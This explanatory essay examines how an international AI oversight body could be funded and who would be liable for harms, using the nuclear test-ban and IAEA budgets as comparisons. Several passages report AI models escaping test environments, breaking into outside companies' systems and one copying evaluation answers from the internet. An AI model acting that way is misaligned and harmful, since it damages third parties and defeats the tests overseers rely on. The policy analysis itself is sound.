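# Funding an international AI oversight body, and sharing liability when it fails

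## The proposed body and the basic rules of money and liability

An international AI oversight body would be an organisation of states that sets safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It would verify that developers (the companies and state programmes that train these models) comply with them. Some proposals would let it order a pause in development. As of December 2026, no such body exists. Governments, scientists and AI companies called for one during the year, several of them in response to incidents in which models being tested broke into outside firms' computers.

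Their proposals describe the body's tasks but barely cover who would pay for it, or who would compensate people if a model it had approved caused a disaster. These questions are connected because an organisation that owes compensation usually has to get the money mainly from the same states that pay its running costs.

### What governments, scientists and companies have proposed

The most official proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026. It consists mainly of three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore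 creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (levels of ability that governments would agree to treat as dangerous).

The Call is a weak instrument, and its use of the verb "explore" reflects that. It binds nobody, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, as the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still welcomed it.

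Leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed at the launch, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and the list remains open. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The absence of the United States and China matters most because they lead the field. Without them, the body would have the right to inspect relatively few of the developers that worry its founders.

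The Call does not mention money. This is a little odd, because its second request is that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Somebody would have to pay for that access even if no new institution were created.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, which his office calls the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. On 10 November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies,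 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but no longer Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris signatories left safety standards to "competent national authorities" and did not ask for a new international regulator. They agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reports would help. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

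On liability, though, Paris went further than the Call, which does not address it. Policy makers recognised that legal frameworks need to clarify "responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages", including harm that crosses borders. Government.nl's text gives two purposes for this, protecting those affected and giving AI companies legal certainty. These can conflict, since a low cap on damages gives companies certainty but leaves victims undercompensated. The signatories did not settle who should be liable for the damage, or under whose law. They also did not mention funding for any international work. The declaration refers to "adequate resources" only when describing what developers should devote to their own internal governance.

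In between, on 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter with a narrower request. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* gives the number of signatories as around 400, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) gives 499 by 19 October. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They first recommend that organisations working with models capable of cyberattacks initially air-gap those models, cutting them off from outside networks. An international body would then standardise safer ways of giving such models internet access and keep a record of containment failures. Reports to that body would be compulsory and eventually public. The three recommendations, which dpa-AFX quoted, name no funder.

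Not everyone sees the need. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents are mostly engineering failures. His argument is weaker against this letter than against warnings of extinction, because common containment standards can remedy bad engineering, and the signatories themselves blame poor cybersecurity practice as well as the models' behaviour.

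OpenAI had already asked for more than any of these groups. In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan dated 8 June 2026, the company's chief executive and chief scientist wrote that an international organisation should enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs supported compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI did not offer to pay for the organisation in either post, or say who should.

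### Four powers, and what each would cost

The proposed bodies differ greatly in strength. The scientists want little more than a standards office with a register of accidents, while OpenAI's leaders have in mind a body that could help slow the whole field. Most of the difference comes from four powers: collecting reports, evaluating models, certifying them and ordering a pause.

A body that only collects reports needs a secure database, analysts and a rule on what counts as an incident. It is cheap, and states have limited reason to resist it, although some will worry about revealing security weaknesses or trade secrets. It could still do useful work. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, and two of those companies learned of the breach from Anthropic, as InfoCom reported. The body would also risk only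 modest blame, because its worst failure would be to receive a warning and not act on it.

Evaluation is a bigger undertaking. The body would have to hire specialists whom developers also want, buy computing power and build facilities secure enough to hold unreleased models. It would also need permission to see those models, which a government can withdraw. According to CNA, until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving early access to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing organisation, even though Britain is an ally. Inspectors from a rival country would probably not be treated better.

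Testing can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The test was ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Anthropic's three cases happened because a testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. An oversight body that ran such tests might therefore be the immediate cause of an accident before it had approved anything.

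Certification means that the body vouches for a model, and perhaps that nobody may release the model without its approval. Costs rise again, because each substantial update needs new tests to keep the certificate accurate, and a developer that fails will want to appeal. States would let foreign officials decide whether their companies can sell a product. The largest change is in the body's exposure to blame, because a certifier invites hospitals, banks and governments to rely on its judgement, whereas an evaluator only reports what it measured. That judgement could be wrong for reasons that are hard to detect. For example, InfoCom described how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got round the limits of a test environment and copied the answers to an evaluation from the internet.

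A pause order costs almost nothing to issue. Checking that developers obey it would cost more, since the body would have to know where large training runs take place and keep inspectors or monitoring equipment there. The heaviest cost would fall outside the body's budget, on the developer that stops work and the state that hosts it. The power to order a pause is the one that states with frontier programmes have most reason to resist, and it exposes the body to blame whether or not it acts. A developer could claim that a needless pause ruined it, and accident victims could claim that the body failed to use its power to prevent their losses. The Call's formula stops just short of giving the body this power. The body would convene states at capability thresholds, but governments would make the decision and be blamed if it was wrong.

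This ranking by cost is only rough, since a reporting body with inspectors in every country could cost more than a certifier that relied on national laboratories.

### Where the money could come from

International organisations draw on three main sources of money. The first is assessed contributions, which each member state must pay under an agreed formula. The UN's regular budget is the standard example. The General Assembly adopts a scale of assessment, which sets each state's percentage share based on national income, with various adjustments. For 2025 to 2027, the United States' share is 22 per cent, the maximum allowed, and China's is about 20 per cent.

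If an oversight body had a budget of $200 million a year (an invented figure) and used the same scale, the United States would pay $44 million and China about $40 million. If those two stayed out, every other UN member joined and the members divided the gap in proportion, each remaining bill would rise by roughly 72 per cent. Germany, which signed the Call, would pay nearly $20 million instead of about $11 million. If only the Call's signatories joined, the bills would be several times higher again, but rich states could still afford them. At this size, the absence of the two leading AI powers would hurt the body much more through lost access than through lost income. Lost income would matter more to a body that ran its own large computing centres.

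Members also do not always pay what they owe. Under the UN Charter, a member can lose its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears (contributions that are due but unpaid) reach two full years' contributions. Such sanctions have not solved the problem, and even the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors guard against the spread of nuclear weapons, has unpaid dues to deal with.

Voluntary contributions are gifts. UNICEF, the UN's fund for children, depends on them entirely. They are attractive for a new organisation because they can arrive quickly, without a treaty or an agreed formula. But a donor can earmark its gift for a named purpose, and can stop giving without breaking any rule. The danger for an oversight body is that a government or company that dislikes a finding can leave the body's money out of its next budget.

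An organisation can also earn its own income. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets most of its income from the fees that companies and inventors pay for international patent and trademark applications. An AI body could charge developers for certification, but only if developers needed the certificate. A body that only collected reports would have very little to sell. Fees also come in only after somebody else has paid for the offices, the staff and the first tests, and they make the body depend on the companies it judges.

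### An invented accident

To see how the liability rules work, imagine that a developer in country A submits a model called Heron to the oversight body. The body's evaluators leave out a test that their manual requires, and the body certifies the model. Three months later, copies of Heron managing freight exploit a flaw in widely used software and shut down ports and hospitals in countries B, C and D. Patients die, and the damage totals $30 billion. The developer can pay $8 billion from its assets and insurance.

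A hospital in country B might first sue the body in a local court. The suit would probably fail, because most international organisations are immune from suits in national courts unless they agree to waive that immunity. The UN's immunity rests on a 1946 convention, and the founders of later organisations have usually adopted something similar. Immunity exists because a member state could otherwise use its own judges to control the organisation. But it also means the judge would dismiss the hospital's case without considering the missing test. The developer has no such immunity, so claimants would sue the developer instead, even if the body had made the worse mistake.

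Immunity prevents a court from hearing a claim, but it does not make the conduct lawful. International responsibility is the duty of a state or an organisation to repair the harm it causes by breaching an obligation under international law. The International Law Commission, the UN's group of legal experts, set out the rules for organisations in articles in 2011. The articles are not a treaty, and lawyers dispute how far they describe binding law. Under them, an organisation is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

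In the Heron case, the first condition is easily met because the evaluators worked for the body. The second depends on the founding treaty. Country B has a claim if the drafters gave the body a duty towards other states to test with care, but it may have none if they left that duty out.

Even a good claim would be difficult to pursue. The hospital would normally need its government to bring the claim on its behalf, and the International Court of Justice could not hear a lawsuit against the body, because only states can be parties to such cases. The body's member states would not be responsible for its breach just because they are members, although a state can accept that responsibility. Also, if the body owed just a tenth of the Heron damage, the debt would equal fifteen years of its budget at $200 million a year.

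Claims against the developer depend on whether liability is fault-based or strict. Under fault-based liability, the hospital must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The developer would respond that it had submitted Heron to the recognised experts and they had certified it. Depending on the national law, that might be a strong defence, and if it succeeded, the hospital could recover from neither the developer nor the certifier, which is immune. Under strict liability, the hospital need only show that Heron caused the damage. The certificate is then no defence, though the developer might still try to recover part of the money from the body. The choice between the two rules therefore matters more once a certifier exists, because a certificate can weaken a victim's case mainly under fault-based liability.

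Even under strict liability, victims cannot collect more money than the developer has. One remedy is a compensation fund, which collects money from states or an industry and pays victims, often for losses above what the liable party can cover. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, for example, collect levies from companies that receive oil by sea and pay for tanker spills when losses exceed the shipowner's liability limit. If a similar fund for AI held $12 billion, the victims of Heron would receive $20 billion, with the other $8 billion coming from the developer. The ports, hospitals and families in countries B, C and D would bear the remaining $10 billion in losses unless their governments compensated them.

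## The test-ban organisation and the cost of starting up

An oversight body that tested and certified frontier models would probably cost at most a few hundred million dollars a year, a small sum compared with what developers spend on training them. Funding the start-up period is harder, because somebody has to pay for laboratories and staff before any state has a treaty duty to contribute, and that period can last much longer than the founders expect.

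### What comparable organisations cost

Justin Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024) is one of the few cost estimates for such a body. Curl collected the recent annual budgets of 20 international organisations, sorted the organisations into six groups by function, and used each group's budgets to estimate what an AI organisation with the same function would cost.

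Building scientific consensus would cost the least, at $5 million to $50 million a year. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which runs on about $10 million. Coordinating policy and enforcing standards would each cost $50 million to $500 million. Managing risks that spread through whole economies, and responding to crises, would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Joint research and sharing the benefits of AI would each cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

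A body that certifies models falls in the range for enforcing standards, and it would move into the next range if it also had to respond to accidents. But the top of each range is ten times the bottom, so a finance ministry could not plan from these figures.

Curl acknowledges that existing budgets are "imperfect proxies": some are too low and others too high. The climate panel is cheap because its scientists volunteer and publish major reports only every five to seven years. An AI panel would have to report more often and pay its experts. Global health funds are expensive because they buy vaccines and equipment, while giving a poor country access to an AI model might cost much less.

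An AI enforcement body is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Curl doubts that the comparison fits, because few states build nuclear weapons but many companies, researchers and governments build AI models. The body's workload depends heavily on which developers the founders decide to cover. Curl counted around 40 companies with the resources to build the most capable models, whereas Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international rules could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest.

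There are two more reasons for caution. An organisation's budget records what its members agreed to pay, which may be less than the work needs. A mature organisation's annual budget also leaves out most of what it cost to build.

National testing institutes are a closer comparison because they already evaluate frontier models. In 2024, Curl put the British institute's budget at £100 million (about $132 million) and the American one's at $10 million. Much of the gap arose because the American institute concentrated on evaluations, while the British one also worked on standards and gave research grants. The £100 million was probably not an annual figure. The British government had announced that sum in 2023 to launch the institute's predecessor, and the AI Security Institute now gives its funding as £66 million per financial year (about $87 million at Curl's exchange rate).

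That money supports more than 100 technical staff, along with policy and operations teams. The £66 million probably understates the full cost of the institute's work, because the institute lists its priority access to publicly funded computing separately. An international body would also have expenses that a national institute can avoid, such as inspections abroad and appeals from developers in several legal systems.

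### A worked budget

Suppose the oversight body evaluates and certifies every frontier model. Belfield expected each of the few leading companies to do a frontier training run only once or twice a year. Ten developers with two new models each would need 20 evaluations a year, and one substantial update to each model would bring the total to 40.

All the quantities and prices in this budget are assumptions, though some have a rough basis. A staff of 250 is larger than the British institute's technical team but smaller than the nuclear test-ban organisation's staff of 325. The computing bill is of the same order as the $30 million a year that the Allen Institute for AI spends on research computing, according to Curl. The costs of secure sites and inspections are much closer to guesses.

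| Annual cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 150 people at $400,000 each, including pensions and recruitment | $60 million |
| Other staff | 100 people at $200,000 each | $20 million |
| Computing | 40 evaluations at $1 million each | $40 million |
| Secure facilities | 2 sites at $10 million each to run and guard | $20 million |
| Inspections | 60 visits to data centres at $250,000 each | $15 million |
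| Offices, travel, legal work and appeals | Lump sum | $15 million |
| Replacing equipment | One tenth of the initial capital | $15 million |
| **Total** | | **$185 million** |

The body would also have one-time start-up costs. Two secure sites at $75 million each would cost $150 million. A working capital fund, the reserve that pays salaries while contributions are late, would need about $46 million to cover three months. The founders would have to find roughly $196 million on top of the first year's running costs. They could spread this over several years by opening one site first and hiring gradually.

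Staff is the largest annual item, at 43 per cent of the total. If the body had to pay $1 million a year for each technical specialist to compete with developers for hires, the total would rise to $275 million. Computing is less than a quarter of the budget but harder to predict. It would exceed staff costs if the average evaluation cost more than $2 million, and at $5 million per evaluation the total would reach $345 million.

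The body could avoid most of the computing bill by running its tests on the developers' own machines. It would then cost about $145 million a year but rely on companies to be honest about the test environment, and a company could delay an unwelcome evaluation by claiming that its machines were busy. A body with inspectors could check some of this, but the $40 million would still buy some independence as well as processing time.

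The total falls inside Curl's range for enforcing standards, but that range is wide enough to include half or double the total, so the match is only weak evidence that the total is right. Fees would cover little of the budget at first, since Curl estimates that auditing developers would bring in $10 million a year, about a twentieth of what is needed.

### Building a system before the treaty takes effect

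States have already paid for an international verification system without waiting for its treaty to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. That day 71 states signed it, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. But it cannot take effect until 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, meaning that they have formally agreed to be bound by it.

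Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The negotiators wanted the verification system to be ready when the treaty took effect, so in November 1996 the signatories created a preparatory commission, a temporary body that builds an organisation before its founding treaty is in force. The commission calls itself CTBTO, the abbreviation for the future organisation. Its secretariat started work in Vienna in March 1997, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). All 187 signatories are members, whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

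The commission's mandate includes provisionally operating the monitoring system and its data centre (CTBTO, 2025), so it can run the system every day and send the results to member states even though, legally, it is still preparing to do so.

The plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans or the atmosphere, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, the commission had certified 293 stations and had not started work on 13.

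The monitoring network was useful before it was finished. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the network was about 60 per cent complete when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, yet it detected the explosion, which most estimates put at or below one kiloton. In 2013, member states received the first data on another North Korean test in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced it. After the 2006 test, critics of the treaty replied that North Korea had not tried to hide it, and that a state could evade detection by testing in a large underground cavity or during an earthquake.

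Building the system cost about $1 billion by a common estimate, but people who quote this round figure do not always make clear whether it includes some years of operation. The commission's total income since 1997 is easier to approximate. Its annual budget was about $100 million in 2007 and $139 million in 2025. Allowing for smaller budgets in the first years, member states have been asked for about $3 billion, not adjusted for inflation, to build and run the system.

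### What the commission costs now

The 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. The commission asks for money in both currencies because it has costs in both. It calculates the total of $139.3 million by counting each euro as one dollar. The euro was worth more than a dollar throughout 2025, so the real cost in dollars was several million higher.

Actual spending in 2025 was higher still, at $158 million. Most of the difference came from money the commission had set aside in earlier years, including $23.5 million from its Capital Investment Fund, and some came from a surplus from 2022 and 2023. An organisation with expensive equipment needs such savings because stations wear out at times that do not match an annual budget.

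The savings have not solved the problem. The commission has postponed replacing major equipment that is past its planned life, and CTBTO warned that this cannot continue indefinitely. In November 2025, member states nevertheless froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 at the 2025 level. *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership* (2025), a notice about the country whose ambassador chaired the budget negotiations, mentions "widely disparate views on the budget level". If inflation is 3 per cent a year, the frozen budget will buy nearly 6 per cent less in 2027 than in 2025.

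In the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026), the EU and its partners said they shared concerns about how the freeze would affect the stations' upkeep. The governments that want the system to last thus belong to a membership that agreed to a budget too small to maintain it comfortably.

A budget freeze would probably hurt an AI body sooner. Seismic stations age slowly and an explosion produces the same kind of shock wave as it did in 1996, but frontier models change every few months. If the average computing cost of an evaluation doubled from $1 million to $2 million while the budget in the worked example stayed at $185 million, the body would have to save $40 million elsewhere, equal to half its payroll. Alternatively, it could save money by testing each model less thoroughly while still issuing certificates, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

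### Dues and arrears

The commission divides its budget by the UN's scale of assessment, adjusted for its slightly smaller membership. Rich states therefore pay most of it, whatever they think of the treaty. Curl prefers formulas that tie a member's bill to its stake in the organisation. The International Maritime Organization, for instance, uses the tonnage of each state's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization uses shares of trade.

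For an AI body, the equivalent might be each state's share of the world's AI computing power. This would be fairer to countries with no frontier developers, but it would probably place well over half the bill on the United States and China, whose refusal to pay would pose the greatest risk to the body.

Countries that sign the test-ban treaty are obliged to pay, but the penalty for not paying is mild. A signatory loses its vote if it does not pay in full within a year of receiving the bill. The United States lost its vote this way in May 2007 (The Washington Times, 2007). It was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget and had run up arrears of $38 million since 2002. The Bush administration opposed the treaty, and most of its political appointees working on the issue appeared untroubled by the loss. Officials in Vienna worried more that other countries would copy the United States.

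Curl suggests that an AI organisation could impose stronger penalties by suspending a debtor's access to scientific reports, model evaluations or computing. Withholding reports is reasonable, but withholding evaluations from a state with frontier developers would stop the body from testing some of the models it most needs to test.

Payment has become less reliable again. By the end of 2025, the commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, compared with around 95 per cent at the same point in 2024. The United States had almost certainly paid part of its bill, because it owes more than a fifth of the total and the rate would otherwise have been below 80 per cent.

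The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's contributions in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid part. The United States was on neither list. It may still pay, since it often pays international organisations late in the year. But the secretariat must pay its staff and contractors in the meantime, and in May the EU asked it to share any contingency plans for unpaid contributions.

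In the worked budget, an American share of 22 per cent would be about $41 million, so the $46 million working capital fund would just cover one year in which the United States paid nothing. If China also withheld its share of about 20 per cent, the gap would be $78 million, and the body would run out of money before the end of the year unless it cut its work. To cover both shortfalls, it would need a fund of about five months' costs, which other members would still have to refill afterwards.

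### What Congress refuses to fund

The United States has also restricted how the commission may use American funds. In 2017, the Trump administration requested $31 million, the full American contribution for the 2018 fiscal year, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*. Later that year, Congress barred funding for the commission except for the monitoring system and for distributing related analysis. The House of Representatives had added the restriction to its version of the annual defence bill. The Senate's version had no similar clause, but negotiators kept the House's in the final text as section 1279E, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Analysis of Fiscal Year 2018*.

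On a plain reading, the clause excludes the commission's campaign for more ratifications, which is one of its two main activities. It also seems to exclude preparations for on-site inspections, in which teams would search the area of a suspected test. Both activities are smaller than monitoring. At the end of 2025, 181 of the commission's 325 staff worked in the two divisions that run the stations and the data centre, and 33 worked on inspections.

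The immediate effect may therefore be small. If the whole American contribution goes to monitoring, the commission can spend more of other members' money on inspections and diplomacy. The Arms Control Association's *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding* judged that the restriction might not materially change the total available for the monitoring system, but objected to the signal the restriction sent. The restriction would matter more if the American government deducted the cost of the forbidden activities from its payment, because the unpaid amount would become arrears.

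The clause was still law more than eight years later, in June 2026, when Representative Bill Foster proposed repealing it in a one-sentence amendment to that year's defence bill (Foster, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

An AI body should expect the same treatment. A legislature could agree to pay for incident reports, which help its own security agencies, and refuse to pay for the inspectors who would check a pause. The state's contribution would still formally be assessed, but the state would in effect be earmarking it. The founders could reduce this risk by having members approve a single budget and counting a restricted payment as incomplete, though they could not make a national parliament vote for the money.

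### What an AI preparatory commission could do

The test-ban commission shows that states will pay for verification for decades before a treaty binds them, even when some of the most powerful refuse to ratify. Signing is politically easier than ratifying. An American president, for example, can sign a treaty without the Senate's consent, and the country can then take part in the preparatory work and receive the results. A similar commission for AI could hire evaluators, build the first secure site and agree on test methods within a few years. It could also test models from developers that volunteered.

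However, the AI commission would be less able to gather evidence on its own than the test-ban commission. A seismic station can detect an explosion in another country without permission, but an AI evaluator needs permission to see a model, so during the provisional period the AI commission would depend on cooperation for nearly all its evidence. The test-ban commission's closest equivalent to AI inspection is sending inspectors to a suspected site, which it cannot do until the treaty takes effect.

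States must sign an agreement before a preparatory commission can spread the cost among them, and the commission cannot by itself bring in a state that has not signed. The United States and China signed the test-ban treaty on its first day, and both became contributors. Neither signed the Call for control of frontier AI or the Paris Declaration, which are much less demanding than the treaty.

The clause naming 44 states is especially relevant to drafting an AI treaty. It protected each nuclear-capable state from being bound while its rivals remained free, but it also gave each one a veto over whether the treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, to take effect. Its preparatory commission began work in 1993 and handed over to a permanent organisation in 1997. The US Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect, partly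 because American officials did not want the organisation to start without them.

The chemical weapons formula seems better for an AI body, since a treaty that needed American and Chinese ratification might wait as long as the test ban has. But the treaty could then take effect without either country, leaving a permanent organisation with full legal powers over few frontier developers.

### A start paid for by one host state

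One government could avoid the wait by paying for everything at first. Britain has come close to this with the AI Security Institute, which needed no treaty, agreed formula or reserve against foreign arrears. The institute could offer salaries and computing on terms that one government controlled. Belfield proposed building on such institutes. Allied countries would run joint evaluations through the institutes' network, develop common safeguards, and later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. The agency would then have working methods and experienced staff before its founding treaty.

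This costs the host much more than ordinary membership would. The worked budget equals about £140 million a year, roughly twice the current funding of the British institute. If all UN members shared it on the UN scale, Britain would pay about 4 per cent, or $7 million. A host might accept the difference for a few years in return for influence and a head start in expertise, but it would have little reason to do so permanently. A new government could also end the arrangement in a single budget.

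Companies can pay part of the cost, but their money creates a conflict of interest if the recipient later judges their models. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, and Microsoft and others have added support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's pledge equals about 8 per cent of the institute's annual funding. That is tolerable for a separate research programme, but it would be harder to defend if the money paid the people who decided whether OpenAI could release a model. A foundation would have fewer such conflicts but could withdraw its funding just as easily. The UN could cover the initial costs only if its members agreed, as they did for the International Seabed Authority.

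Trust is the bigger problem. The British institute recruits partly from the national security community, which helps it understand cyberattacks and biological weapons but would make China reluctant to send it an unreleased model. Even if foreign members joined its board and the host government promised not to read their data, a rival would have to rely on that promise while the same government controlled the building, the staff and the money.

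Combining the two routes would avoid some of these problems. The host could pay the $150 million for the secure sites, while a preparatory commission employed the staff and collected annual contributions from its signatories. A change of government in the host country would then threaten the sites, but not the funding for staff salaries. The founders would need to put at least one site outside the host's territory so that the host's security services could not control access to every model under test.

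## The nuclear agency, paid for by the states it inspects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a founding treaty in force and inspectors with a legal right to enter other countries' facilities, both of which the test-ban commission is still waiting for. Its members are also legally required to fund it. Even so, in June 2026 the agency had only enough money for about two more months, because more than half of its members had not paid that year's dues.

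An AI oversight body would probably borrow many of the agency's financial rules, so it matters which of those rules failed. One draft AI treaty borrows the agency's scale of assessment.

### How the agency raises its money

Assessed contributions pay for the regular budget, which covers inspections, safety work and administration. In 2024, these contributions came to €423.3 million, or 58 per cent of the agency's total revenue of €724.1 million. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions.

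Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* reports that the agency requested a regular budget of €427.7 million a year for 2024 and 2025. *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*, from the IAEA, explains that the agency kept to zero real growth that year. Members then froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, so it is probably now between €430 million and €450 million.

Like the test-ban commission, the agency adjusts the UN's scale of assessment to its own membership to set each member's base rate. It then separates the cost of safeguards from its other costs. Safeguards are the inspections and analysis that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they take up about 39 per cent of the regular budget.

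Poorer members have had a discount on safeguards, which the agency calls shielding, since 1971. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, required all its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Many of these were developing countries that could not easily afford the extra cost. Suppose safeguards cost €160 million and the shielded states, whose base rates add up to 10 per cent, pay half price. They pay €8 million instead of €16 million, and the other members cover the difference, which raises their safeguards bills by about 6 per cent.

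In 2006, members began phasing out the discount over 7 to 25 years, depending on each country's income. On that schedule, only the least developed countries still have it, and theirs ends in about 2031. An AI body could offer a similar discount to countries that have no frontier developers and object to paying for inspections elsewhere. Its founders should probably set an end date at the start, since the nuclear agency will have taken 60 years to introduce and remove its discount.

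Voluntary contributions mainly support technical help for developing countries, the protection of nuclear material from theft, and research and training for safeguards. Members agree on a target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, which pays for the technical help. When the agency allocates projects, it considers whether a country has paid its share of that target.

The nuclear agency must pay for inspections from its regular budget. An AI body would benefit from the same rule, because it prevents a state from earmarking money for inspections of a rival, or from stopping an inspection at home by withdrawing a voluntary contribution.

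The agency's working capital fund holds less than one month's regular budget. Under the IAEA's Financial Regulation 5.05, members must pay their contributions by the first day of the year or within 30 days of receiving the Director General's request, whichever is later. The secretariat also asks them when they will pay, so it can forecast its cash.

Missing the deadline has almost no consequences at first. As at the UN, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' contributions, and even then the other members can let it keep voting if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A state that pays a quarter of the budget could therefore owe almost half of one year's budget and still vote.

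### Zero growth and a heavier workload

Since the 1980s, members have pushed for zero real growth, under which the regular budget rises only with inflation. In APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, former officials John Carlson and John Tilemann trace the policy to the Geneva Group, an alliance of major Western contributors. They say the group applied it throughout the UN system, whatever an organisation's role. The policy later became zero nominal growth, a complete freeze like the test-ban commission's.

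The agency cannot reduce its inspections to match, because its safeguards agreements oblige it to verify nuclear material wherever they apply. Both the amount of material and the number of facilities keep increasing. The regular budget for safeguards rose 25 per cent, from €131 million in 2014 to €163.8 million in 2023, but prices in the euro area rose by nearly as much. The agency therefore had roughly the same real resources to verify more material at more facilities.

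High inflation made even zero real growth hard to get. Mayhew and Kirsten report that the agency needed an increase of 11.6 per cent for 2023 to keep up with prices, but members approved 6.6 per cent. The shortfall was nearly €20 million on a budget of about €390 million.

The agency has tried to fill such gaps with donations. The planned work in its budget that assessed contributions don't cover rose from about €102 million in 2018 to about €150 million in 2023. Carlson and Tilemann point out that some governments insisted on a small regular budget and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The regular budget is therefore a poor guide to what the agency's work costs.

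The freeze for 2026 and 2027 is tighter than zero real growth. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, described it in February as "another reduction of 3.8% per annum". Two years at that rate would leave the agency with about 7 per cent less purchasing power. The EU told the agency's budget committee in May that consecutive frozen budgets would be unsustainable, but supported the budget "in the spirit of consensus".

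These governments agree that the budget is too small but want the money for different things. The EU stresses safety, security and safeguards, while the Group of 77 wants dependable funding for technical cooperation. Mayhew and Kirsten say the usual disagreement in budget talks is over how to balance promoting nuclear technology with policing it.

Inspected states sometimes take a side in this too. In July 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained of a "hyperfocus on safeguards" and said that the agency spent most of its regular budget on them. Safeguards are the largest programme, but they take 39 per cent of that budget, which is less than half.

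Member states would have similar arguments over an AI body that both inspected developers and gave poorer countries access to computing power. The assistance might win votes to create the body, but afterwards any increase in funding for inspectors would probably need a matching increase for assistance. States that wanted a small budget could exploit that by opposing both.

### The 2026 cash crisis

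A budget freeze limits what the agency may spend, and late dues can leave it without the cash to spend even that. Late payment was already a serious problem in November 2025, when Director General Rafael Grossi warned the board about it. The EU replied that all its member states had already paid in full.

At the end of 2025, members still owed €124.2 million to the regular budget, nearly a third of that year's assessment. The EU called the increase in arrears "unprecedented". If the United States paid a quarter of the budget, its contribution for the year would be about €107 million, a little less than the total owed. Few other members have bills large enough to account for so much debt, which suggests but does not prove that the United States owed most of it.

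In June 2026, Grossi told the Board of Governors that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid, including some with the largest bills, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

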